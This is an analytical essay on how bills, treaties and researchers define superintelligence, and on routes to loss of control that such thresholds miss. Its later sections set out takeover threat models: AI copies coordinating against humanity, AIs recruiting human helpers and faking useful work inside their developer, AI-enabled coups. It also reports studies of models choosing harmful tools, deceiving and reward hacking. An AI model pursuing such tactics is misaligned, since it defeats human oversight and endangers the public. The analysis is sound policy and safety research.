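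The same bill uses an "any" rule for incidents. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any one of seven things, including an AI behaving contrary to its instructions. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page from June 2026, lists two cosponsors and no later action.

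### The Sanders-Casar bill

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, described it as "forthcoming legislation". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement cited the July break-in at Hugging Face.

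*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines an AI as superintelligent if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be made to. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

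An obvious objection to the first definition is that it covers human-level AI. An AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most authors mean by AGI, and Google DeepMind sets a much higher bar for superintelligence, at the level of tens of thousands of experts. OpenAI declared the "AGI era" on the same day, when it released GPT-6 Astra. If the company was right, GPT-6 Astra already met this definition of superintelligence.

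The full bill appeared on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its first definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Requiring a system to beat people in most domains or tasks resolves part of the objection, since a system that only equals them would no longer qualify. But a system slightly better than an average person at 51% of tasks still might qualify, and that is far below what Good, Bostrom or the DeepMind group had in mind.

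A supporter could reply that a ban should begin at the human level, because AI that matches human researchers might soon build something much stronger. This is a serious argument for a safety margin, but a ban with that margin would also cover AGI, and people who support a ban on superintelligence may not realize this. The penalties also make precision important. According to Sanders and Casar, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", so developers would need to know before they began a project whether the result would be illegal.

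A court would have to rely on proxies to apply the second definition, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could disempower humanity. The definition also includes "undermining" a government, which is a much lower standard than overthrowing one. A system that produced effective political propaganda might meet it.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, or modifying its own functions. If any one of these is enough to trigger the ban, this part of the bill could cover more AI systems than its definitions of superintelligence do, since testers have already caught AI models deceiving people. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the new department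 to watch for.

The bill would also use computing power as a trigger, pausing work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree on much milder rules.

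### The British bill and the shutdown amendment

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, defines superintelligence by a security outcome rather than by comparison with human intelligence. Under the bill, an AI is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

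Any one of the five verbs is enough, but the bill is less clear about whether any one of the authorities is enough. A court might have to decide whether an AI that could defeat the police but not the army would qualify. A very good hacking system might meet the definition without any other unusual ability if it could do serious enough damage, while a brilliant scientific assistant that posed no threat to the authorities would not meet it.

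The bill also lists four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. They correspond closely to four of Bostrom's six superpowers. A fifth, intelligence amplification, appears separately as automated AI research, which the bill would ban. The sixth, strategizing, is missing, although a minister could add it. Leaving it out makes the bill easier to enforce because strategizing is hard to measure, but a system needs it to combine the other skills into a plan.

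An AI has a precursor skill only if it can use the skill "independently". The AI still counts as independent if people supply resources or follow its directions without controlling the important steps. For example, an AI that designed a dangerous protein and persuaded a stranger to mix the ingredients would count as independent.

The bill would make it a crime to do work designed to produce a "material improvement" in any one of the four skills. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase, and the bill sets no minimum level. One of the skills, acquiring money, includes running a business profitable enough to pay for staff or infrastructure, so a company that trained an AI to run its shops better might commit an offence even if the AI was far from superintelligent. People convicted of developing superintelligence, or of helping to, could go to prison for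 life.

The gain-the-rest argument appears in the bill too. Ministers would have to make rules about unlisted abilities that could produce "transferable gains" in a listed one. General programming ability is an obvious candidate because it helps with hacking, but restricting it would affect most of the AI industry.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

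Sobel and ControlAI also worked on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". More than ten MPs from several parties backed the proposal.

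The "and" makes this definition stricter than the one in Sobel's other bill. An AI that could cripple Britain's power grid without upsetting relations between other countries would not meet it. The stricter definition is poorly suited to an emergency power, because officials might have to prove its most speculative part while an attack was under way. This problem would matter less if ministers could also use the power against emergencies involving ordinary AI.

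| | Hawley-Blumenthal | Sanders-Casar | UK bill | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | all of three | either of two | one outcome | all of three |
| Human-level ability or better at most tasks | necessary | sufficient | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Self-modification | necessary | precursor | not in the definition; automated AI research is a separate offence | irrelevant |
| Power over people or governments | must plausibly be able to get round human control | sufficient, if it could disempower humanity | necessary | necessary |
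| Computing trigger | more than $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{25}$ or more operations | none | none |
| Status | in committee (June 2026) | introduced September 2026 | introduced | proposed |

An office assistant that outperformed people at most mental work but couldn't change itself would be superintelligent under the Sanders-Casar bill but not under the other three. A hacking system that could cripple the police and intelligence services but did everything else badly would probably qualify under the UK bill. This system would not meet the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, and its status under the Sanders-Casar bill would depend on how "undermining" is interpreted.

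### The ten-domain AGI score

Scores avoid the choice between "all" and "any" by measuring how much of each ability an AI has. The best-known recent example comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human ability tests, to divide intelligence into ten domains:

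- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These models are now old, but they show the method's main weakness, which is that a total can hide a zero in one domain. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

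Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They add that developers can disguise such a gap by giving a model a very long text to work from. This helps for a while but fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

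As Aguilera Briones notes, deciding the domains in advance still prevents a developer from passing by choosing the domains where its system excels.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way of combining the same results, based on the generalized mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. If $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is an "all" rule. As $p$ rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest score, which is an "any" rule. Raising $p$ therefore moves the formula from the "all" rule,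 through the average, towards the "any" rule.

Fourati scores GPT-5 at 58% by the ordinary average and 16% by the geometric mean. He prefers to average the results for every $p$ between −1 and 1, which gives 24%.

The 16% is of limited use because it depends heavily on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for GPT-5's zero. Without a substitute, the geometric mean would be zero, and substituting 1% would raise it to about 39%. The formula is more useful once every domain has a nonzero score. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30% of full marks, its average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would be about 54%, with no substitute needed.

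An average, such as the Legg-Hutter score, can hide a dangerous strength as well as a gap. Suppose an AI scores 100% on biology and zero on strategy, self-sufficiency and escape. Its average is 25%, lower than that of a harmless system that scores 30% on everything. The biology specialist's geometric mean would be even lower, at zero.

The ten-domain score also can't identify superintelligence. Each domain contributes at most 10%, so an AI that proves famous conjectures scores no higher in mathematics than one that has mastered calculus.

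### A statistical lead over expert teams

Chojecki's scale does extend to superintelligence. It combines its ten ability scores with a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any of them makes the whole index zero. At the top level, it compares the AI with teams of human experts on families of related tasks, under the same conditions. For each family $F_i$, the AI's margin is

$$m(F_i) = \frac{q_A(F_i) - q_H(F_i)}{\sigma_\Delta(F_i)}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta(F_i) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(\text{differences})}{\sqrt{|F_i|}}$$

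Here $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the AI's work and the experts' work, sd is the standard deviation of the differences between their results on each task, and $|F_i|$ is the number of tasks in the family. Chojecki suggests a margin of at least 2, which corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level. The AI must reach this margin in at least 95% of families, though the formal condition also includes the words "for all", which would mean 100%.

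This is far more testable than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but it measures how certain testers are that the AI leads, rather than the size of the lead. Suppose the AI beats the experts by an average of 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks its margin is 0.5, which fails. With 400 tasks its margin is 2, which passes, even though the AI is no better. A definition of superintelligence should also set a minimum size for the lead, as the DeepMind group does by requiring tenfold speed.

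Beating the experts is only one of six requirements, and an AI must meet them all. The others cover:

- self-improvement that is not slowing down in at least 80% of task families, and slows only slightly in the rest
- near-maximum scores for coordination and for accurate beliefs about the world, plus physical skill where it applies
- a near-maximum score for work done per dollar
- frequent discovery of useful new tools or improvements to itself
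- two large jumps in the overall index beyond the level for full AGI

Requiring some of these criteria is questionable. An AI could far outperform every expert team and still fail to qualify because it had stopped improving or was expensive to run. For a government worried about takeover, excluding such an AI would mean missing a serious danger.

Random variation makes the combined test even harder to pass. Suppose an AI's true lead gives it an expected margin of 3 in each of 20 families. Its measured margin will exceed 2 in any given family about 84% of the time, but if the results vary independently, it will exceed 2 in all 20 only about 3% of the time. Testers could avoid this by using more tasks, but smaller leads would then pass, so the test would have an even greater need for a minimum lead size.

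### Limiting computation instead of ability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that warns of extinction from superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that avoids testing abilities altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the treaty's main limits apply to the computation used in training:

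| Operations used in training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | no approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | prohibited |

The strict limit is a tenth of the Sanders-Casar trigger and a hundredth of the Hawley-Blumenthal one. It is also below the computation used to train some well-known models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

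Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for limiting computation. First, nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Testing for them requires a trained model, which may already be dangerous, while a limit on computation applies before training starts. Second, inspectors can monitor computation, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies make. The treaty would bar any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s from operating outside monitored facilities.

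A limit of 16 chips is plausible. If each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach $10^{22}$ operations in about a week but need about two years to reach $10^{24}$. A small secret group could therefore do some training that should have been monitored, but would struggle to exceed the strict limit.

Computation is only a proxy for ability, and the relationship between them changes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run of $10^{24}$ operations could reach a level of ability that would have taken $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations at the start. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computation.

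A limit on training computation would have two other gaps even if existing algorithms stopped improving. It doesn't count the extra computation that can make a model more capable while people are using it, and researchers might find a completely different way of building AI that needs much less computation.

The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because research could still advance AI if the treaty stopped only the growth of computation. Officials would have to decide which research leads towards superintelligence, which brings back some of the difficulty of defining dangerous ability. No government has adopted the draft,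 and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, recommends a less drastic combination, with a computing threshold as a first filter and ability tests as a complement. This would spare small developers expensive tests. But if regulators test only the models that exceed the threshold, the combination becomes an "all" rule, because a model must have both large training and dangerous ability to qualify. A specialized biology model trained with modest computing power could be very dangerous and never be tested.

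## How danger can come before the listed thresholds are crossed

A missed danger occurs when AI does great harm without crossing any listed threshold. Some cases are easy to fix. If a regulator overlooks a specialized biology model because it was trained with little compute, the regulator can lower the compute cutoff. Cases are harder to fix when the AI really is below every threshold and the danger comes from something the thresholds don't measure, such as how many copies are running or who gives them orders.

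Suppose a definition lists four abilities: mastery of biology, superhuman strategy, self-sufficiency and escape. People could lose control in several ways before an AI had any of these abilities.

### People as the AI's hands

The first argument is about self-sufficiency:

- AIs that want lasting control over people need physical work done, such as repairing power lines and guarding buildings.
- People will do this work for pay, because the AIs have deceived them, or because they are afraid.
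- A ruler can depend on workers and still control them.
- Therefore AIs could take over while they still need people.

Cotra, who proposed the self-sufficiency milestone, accepts that this is plausible, and says developers certainly shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before adopting safety measures.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs might recruit human helpers. They could use deception or blackmail, or honestly say that they will probably end up in charge and will treat their allies well. The helpers would earn money from inventions or trading strategies the AIs gave them, then rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because this "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it very hard to detect. AIs could also hide inside the company that runs them by faking evidence of useful work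 while using its servers for their own plans.

How plausible this is depends on how many helpers the AIs need. There are about 5 billion people of working age, so one in 50,000 would have to agree if the AIs needed 100,000 helpers, and one in 100 if they needed 50 million, which fits Timothy B. Lee's estimate of tens of millions. No one could recruit 50 million people in secret, so the AIs would have to gain control of existing companies and governments, whose staff already follow instructions.

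History supports the premise about rulers, since every dictator has depended on soldiers, officials and workers. But that dependence also limits what a ruler can do. Power-station staff could shut down the AIs by walking out, though this would also cut off everyone else's electricity. Their threat would be credible only if enough of them acted together and could bear the consequences, and AIs that read their messages could make organizing hard.

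The argument refutes the view that AIs must be self-sufficient to take over, but not Cotra's narrower claim that they would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone. AIs that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them free. Cotra considered forecasting takeover directly, but found it too unclear what would count as a takeover.

### Karnofsky's argument from copies

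Karnofsky also argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than individual people:

- Training a human-level AI takes far more computation than running it.
- Whoever trains one can therefore run an enormous number of copies on the same computers.
- A population that large, with human-level skills, could gain enough money, technology and weapons to defeat humanity if its members worked together.
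- Therefore AI could defeat humanity without any single copy being superhuman.

The number of copies, $N$, is

$$N = \frac{C}{c \times T}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training, $c$ is the number of operations per second needed to run one copy, and $T$ is how many seconds each copy runs. Karnofsky takes $C$ as $10^{30}$ and $c$ as $10^{14}$, which gives $10^{16}$ seconds of running time, or about 320 million years. The developer could run about 320 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more efficiently.

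These figures come from Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI. Karnofsky assumes that such AI arrives around 2036 as a single system trained in a single run, and calls this a simplification. He also assumes that running it takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. Changing only that assumption to match the report would cut the population to 32 million. But Karnofsky says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would raise the population, because the AI would arrive later and take more computation to train.

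The result depends heavily on the size of the training run. If $10^{26}$ operations, the Hawley-Blumenthal trigger, were enough to train a human-level AI that took the same amount of computation to run, the training computers could run only about 32,000 copies for a year, a workforce the size of a large company's rather than a nation's. But the developer might have many other computers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if each needed as much computation as a human brain. It counts each copy as about five workers because copies can work around the clock.

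The premise that AIs would work together is the weakest. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves their reasons for later essays. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of it will be strong enough to win. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power won't protect humans if the AIs share goals and side with one another. He is right, but they might not. Suppose four companies each run 300 million copies and only one company's AIs rebel. The rebels would face three times as many AIs on the human side. But if similar training methods had given all four companies' AIs the same flaw, there might be no AIs on the human side.

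Karnofsky argues that people might not switch off the servers in time. He expects AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a civil war, and by then they might already operate drones, robots and much of the economy. There might be warning signs, but people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see an opportunity.

Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run very few AIs. A single AI could then break into servers and build up a population of copies on idle computers. That AI would cross the escape threshold, so the list covers this danger. The list misses the danger in the version with many copies, because companies would make the copies themselves to earn money, without any AI having to escape.

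Testing one copy would also mislead testers about strategic ability. Hundreds of millions of human-level workers might together plan and fight better than any human organization. Testers can study groups, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Astra up to 64 helper agents, but Karnofsky's population is 5 million times larger. Nobody knows how to predict the behaviour of such a population from a group of 64. The larger population might be weaker than its size suggests, because copies of one model share blind spots and may all make the same mistake.

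### Routes missing from the list

An AI needs only one route to power, and a list of thresholds covers only the routes its author thought of. This is a good reason to distrust any list presented as complete, but it helps improve the list only if critics can name a missing route.

Automated AI research is the clearest candidate for a danger that comes before the listed thresholds are crossed. Planned Obsolescence predicts that it will come before self-sufficiency, so an AI with none of the four listed abilities could produce a successor with all of them.

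A list of thresholds can address this danger by including automated AI research as a fifth item, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, also lists it as a source of risk. A successor produced by this research would be a separate system, so its developer could test it before using it.

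However, the code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If AI progress were five times as fast, the pace in OpenAI's Critical level, those four weeks would bring as much progress as 20 weeks normally do. If a developer let the new model work on its own successor during the tests, the results could describe an outdated system. The extra item is useful only if the developer waits for the results before putting the model to work.

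Economic dependence is harder to add as a threshold because it isn't an ability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which capable AI spreads through the economy, takes over paid work and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. Each system might only do accounting or driving slightly more cheaply than a person. A model that is harmless in a thousand offices could become dangerous if every office used it, so no test of the model would reveal the difference. The paper concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to go into how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

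### Gradual disempowerment

Economic dependence is one part of a broader argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilization without a sudden jump in AI ability and without any AI plotting to seize power:

- Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
- People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
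- As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
- Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies influence the law.
- Therefore people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

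The importance of human work is easy to overlook because no one has seen an economy without it. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If that money went to the AI's owners instead, companies would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted.

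Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Automated security forces would remove another limit on governments, since they could suppress a protest that human soldiers might have joined.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

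People could be disempowered without any AI crossing a threshold that a tester could report, and the early stages might feel like success. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. If the economy starts at 100 units, total wages rise from 60 units to 100, so workers earn two-thirds more even though most of the economy no longer runs on their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can't meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

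Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people form movements, pass laws and sometimes start conflicts. They also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise transform society before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a transformation a "social singularity". The bills to ban superintelligence are early evidence that some people will resist in advance.

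Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat resistance. A company or country that kept people in charge might lose to one that didn't, and companies that profited from AI could spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion.

Both outcomes are possible in a simple model. Let $h$ be people's share of influence over society, from 0 to 1. Each year they lose an amount $a$ to competition from AI and regain some by resisting:

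$$h_{t+1} = h_t - a + r\,h_t(1-h_t)$$

Here $r$ is how strongly people resist. The equation includes the factor $(1-h_t)$ because people resist more when they have lost more, and the factor $h_t$ because they need some influence to resist effectively.

Suppose $r$ is 0.2 and people start with all the influence. If $a$ is 0.04, their share falls to about 72% and settles there. If a crisis then pushed it below about 28%, they would be too weak to recover and would eventually lose the rest. If $a$ is 0.06, resistance is never strong enough, and their influence disappears in about 50 years. Their share takes nearly 20 of those years to fall from 60% to 40%, so people might think they had reached a stable compromise.

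The disagreement is therefore about the sizes of $a$ and $r$, which nobody has measured. Jedlička is right that a decline without opposition is implausible, but opposition might not be enough, and it works best while employers and governments still need people. The point of no return in this model is a level of human influence, so a list of AI abilities couldn't identify it, though it could help predict how fast $a$ will grow.

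### People directing weaker systems

Someone who directs an AI can supply what it lacks. A criminal supplies a motive and can carry out physical tasks, while a head of state can supply an army, a budget and legal authority. An AI that is harmless alone may therefore be very dangerous when such a person directs it, even if it hasn't crossed any threshold for what it can do alone.

Uplift thresholds address this problem for biological weapons, because they measure what a person can do with the AI's help, but they work less well for seizures of political power. Forethought describes three ways a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Leaders could replace human staff with AIs loyal only to them, the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others later use, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

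Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategic planning, so its scenarios mostly involve systems above some of the thresholds. The route through loyal staff could work with less capable systems, because a robot guard has to be reliable and obedient but doesn't have to be better at strategy than a general. In one of Forethought's examples, a government hurries to buy robot soldiers during an international crisis. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and the robots later obey some illegal orders.

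Ordinary AI can also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose a coup needs 100 conspirators and each has an independent 3% chance of giving it away. The chance that all of them keep the secret is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, even if it works no better than they did, the chance rises to $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, similarly argues that as strong hacking tools spread, fewer people are needed to disrupt important systems at a critical moment, and the group may not need overwhelming force.

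Surveillance is an even clearer case. If 50 million people each send 20 messages a day, a government that wants to read them all must read a billion messages a day. That would take a million people reading 1,000 messages each. An AI that reads less carefully than a person could still do the job, even though it wouldn't meet any test of superhuman ability.

A coup would be harder if opponents had AI too and people noticed the government buying robot soldiers, but it could still happen, especially where the law lets the leader buy them. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules limit who controls the AI, and would be useful at almost any level of AI ability. Better-behaved AI would not fully solve the problem either, because an AI could follow its owner's wishes perfectly when the owner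 wanted to seize power.

### What an AI can do and what it tends to do

An AI's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. A model may be able to help someone make a biological weapon and still refuse. *SysAdmin* (2026) states that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

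Suppose two models each do 10 million tasks. Model A tries to break into another computer once in a million tasks and succeeds 90% of the time. Model B tries once in 10,000 tasks and succeeds 20% of the time. Model A will break in about 9 times and Model B about 200 times. A capability test would rank A as far more dangerous, although B does over twenty times as much harm.

Capability tests are designed to exclude a model's tendencies. Testers want to know what would happen if the model tried, so they tell it to try, switch off safeguards and often discard refusals. The better they do this, the less the score depends on what the model would have chosen to do. The score therefore can't establish whether a model is well-behaved or malicious.

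In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AI agents' tendency to choose harmful tools separately from their capabilities. They gave the agents a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool came with an explicit warning about the consequences. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the agents faced pressures such as deadlines or shortages of money. The dangerous tools were simulated, so a model could choose to use an ability it didn't have.

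Sehwag and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% for choosing the harmful tool under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the tool's name made the harm obvious and 59.3% when the same tool had an innocent-sounding name, although the warnings hadn't changed. A model's general ability was largely unrelated to its tendency to choose harmful tools, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will behave better or worse.

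These models are now old, and the test was harsh. The safe tool never worked, so a model had to either break the rules or fail its task, and most real tasks don't force that choice. The scores are better evidence of how models behave under pressure than of how often they would do harm in ordinary use.

Propensities also fit badly into a list of minimum levels. More ability usually improves performance, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. An agent that avoids all risk may never finish its work, and one that ignores risk may delete the wrong files. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that differences in propensity predictably affected the performance of systems with similar abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more propensities, placing each on a scale from −3 to +3 and scoring responses against an interval with both a lower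 and an upper limit.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available evaluations and finds only weak evidence that models could cause a loss of control, but attributes this to immature tests rather than low risk. Evidence is growing for dangerous tendencies such as strategic deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The evidence on situational awareness is more disputed.

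A model's tendencies can also change while its abilities stay the same. The model that OpenAI tested after the July incident tried to compromise infrastructure much less often with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and different instructions could presumably reverse that. A test of tendency may therefore need repeating whenever someone changes the instructions, while a capability threshold needs rechecking when a developer changes the model or its tools.

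A definition of superintelligence can leave out motives, since a kind superintelligence would still be superintelligent. The omission matters when people use the definition to judge when AI becomes dangerous.

### What a better list can fix

The best defence of lists is that people can use them without treating any item as the point where danger begins. Cotra presents self-sufficiency as a minimal threshold and suggests watching for AIs taking steps towards it. The argument about human helpers isn't an objection to using the threshold this way.

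A list can also include earlier signs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports tracking precursors such as autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and AI agents improving the software around them. It also counts passively handing over control as loss of control, and tests for these precursors would not detect that. The European code goes further and lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other sources of risk. These other sources include how many copies of a model can run in parallel, how many people use it and how much human oversight it has. A developer following the code must therefore consider much that a list of capabilities alone would omit.

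The final defence of a list is that general definitions miss most of the same cases. Karnofsky's AIs are individually no cleverer than people, and a robot guard or a message reader may be much less clever. A general definition can include Karnofsky's AIs if it treats all the copies as one system, since 320 million human-level workers far outnumber the tens of thousands of experts in Google DeepMind's definition. But a list can also include them if its strategy item is applied to the whole group.

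| Source of danger | What could be added | What people could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| People as hands | a count of the people AIs still need, and how hard they are to replace | helpers whose work looks legitimate |
| Many copies | tests of groups, and limits on how many copies run | effects that appear only in groups larger than any test |
| Automated AI research | a research threshold, tested before internal use | successors that arrive faster than test results |
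| Gradual disempowerment | measures of human influence, such as labour's share of income | a decline that looks like prosperity |
| Human misuse | uplift thresholds, and rules on who may direct AI | obedient AI doing ordinary work for a ruler |
| Harmful tendencies | separate tests of behaviour | behaviour that appears only outside tests |

The arguments about human helpers and automated research work only against a badly written list. The argument from copies still holds in part, because a company can buy more computers after the tests are over. The arguments about gradual disempowerment and misuse by a ruler hold almost completely. Adding facts about society or rules for people to the list would help with both, and no lower capability threshold could replace those additions. The point about tendencies also holds against any list that covers only abilities.

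If the thresholds were lowered, or the safety margins widened, enough to include Karnofsky's human-level copies, the list would cover every AGI and no longer define superintelligence in the usual sense. A separate warning level avoids that problem, but it helps only if AI reaches that level well before it becomes dangerous. How much warning it gives depends on whether AI gains the listed abilities one by one or almost all together.

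## Whether the listed abilities arrive together

If AI gains the listed abilities together, a test of one is also a rough test of the others. A government could watch whichever ability is easiest to measure, such as hacking, and treat a high score as a sign that AI had also advanced in biology and strategy. If AI gains them separately, it might cross the hacking threshold and still be a poor strategist, so anyone who took the crossing for superintelligence would raise a false alarm. A government that watched only hacking could also miss dangerous abilities in biology.

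Researchers call an AI jagged if it performs far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. The more jagged an AI is, the less we can infer from one listed ability about whether it has the others.

### The one-factor model

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this with a single general ability that contributes to every score. For AI systems, the same model is

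$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a system's score on ability $i$ and $g$ is its common ability, both in standard deviations from the average system. The loading $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly the score depends on $g$. The remainder $e_i$ covers everything particular to that ability, such as special training data, and has no connection with $g$ or with the other remainders. Two abilities can then rise together only through $g$, so their correlation is the product of their loadings:

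$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

If hacking and biology both have loadings of 0.9 and robot repair has a loading of 0.3, hacking correlates with biology at 0.81 but with robot repair at only 0.27.

| Pair | Correlation | Expected second score for a system 2 standard deviations above average in hacking | Chance that a system above average in hacking is above average in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
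| Hacking and biology (0.9 × 0.9) | 0.81 | 1.62 above average | 80% |
| Hacking and robot repair (0.9 × 0.3) | 0.27 | 0.54 above average | 59% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If two abilities were unrelated, the chance would be 50%, so hacking is a useful sign of skill in biology but a very weak sign of skill in robot repair. Better hacking tests wouldn't do much to improve predictions of robot repair, because even a perfect measure of $g$ would correlate with it at only 0.3.

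### Evidence for a common factor

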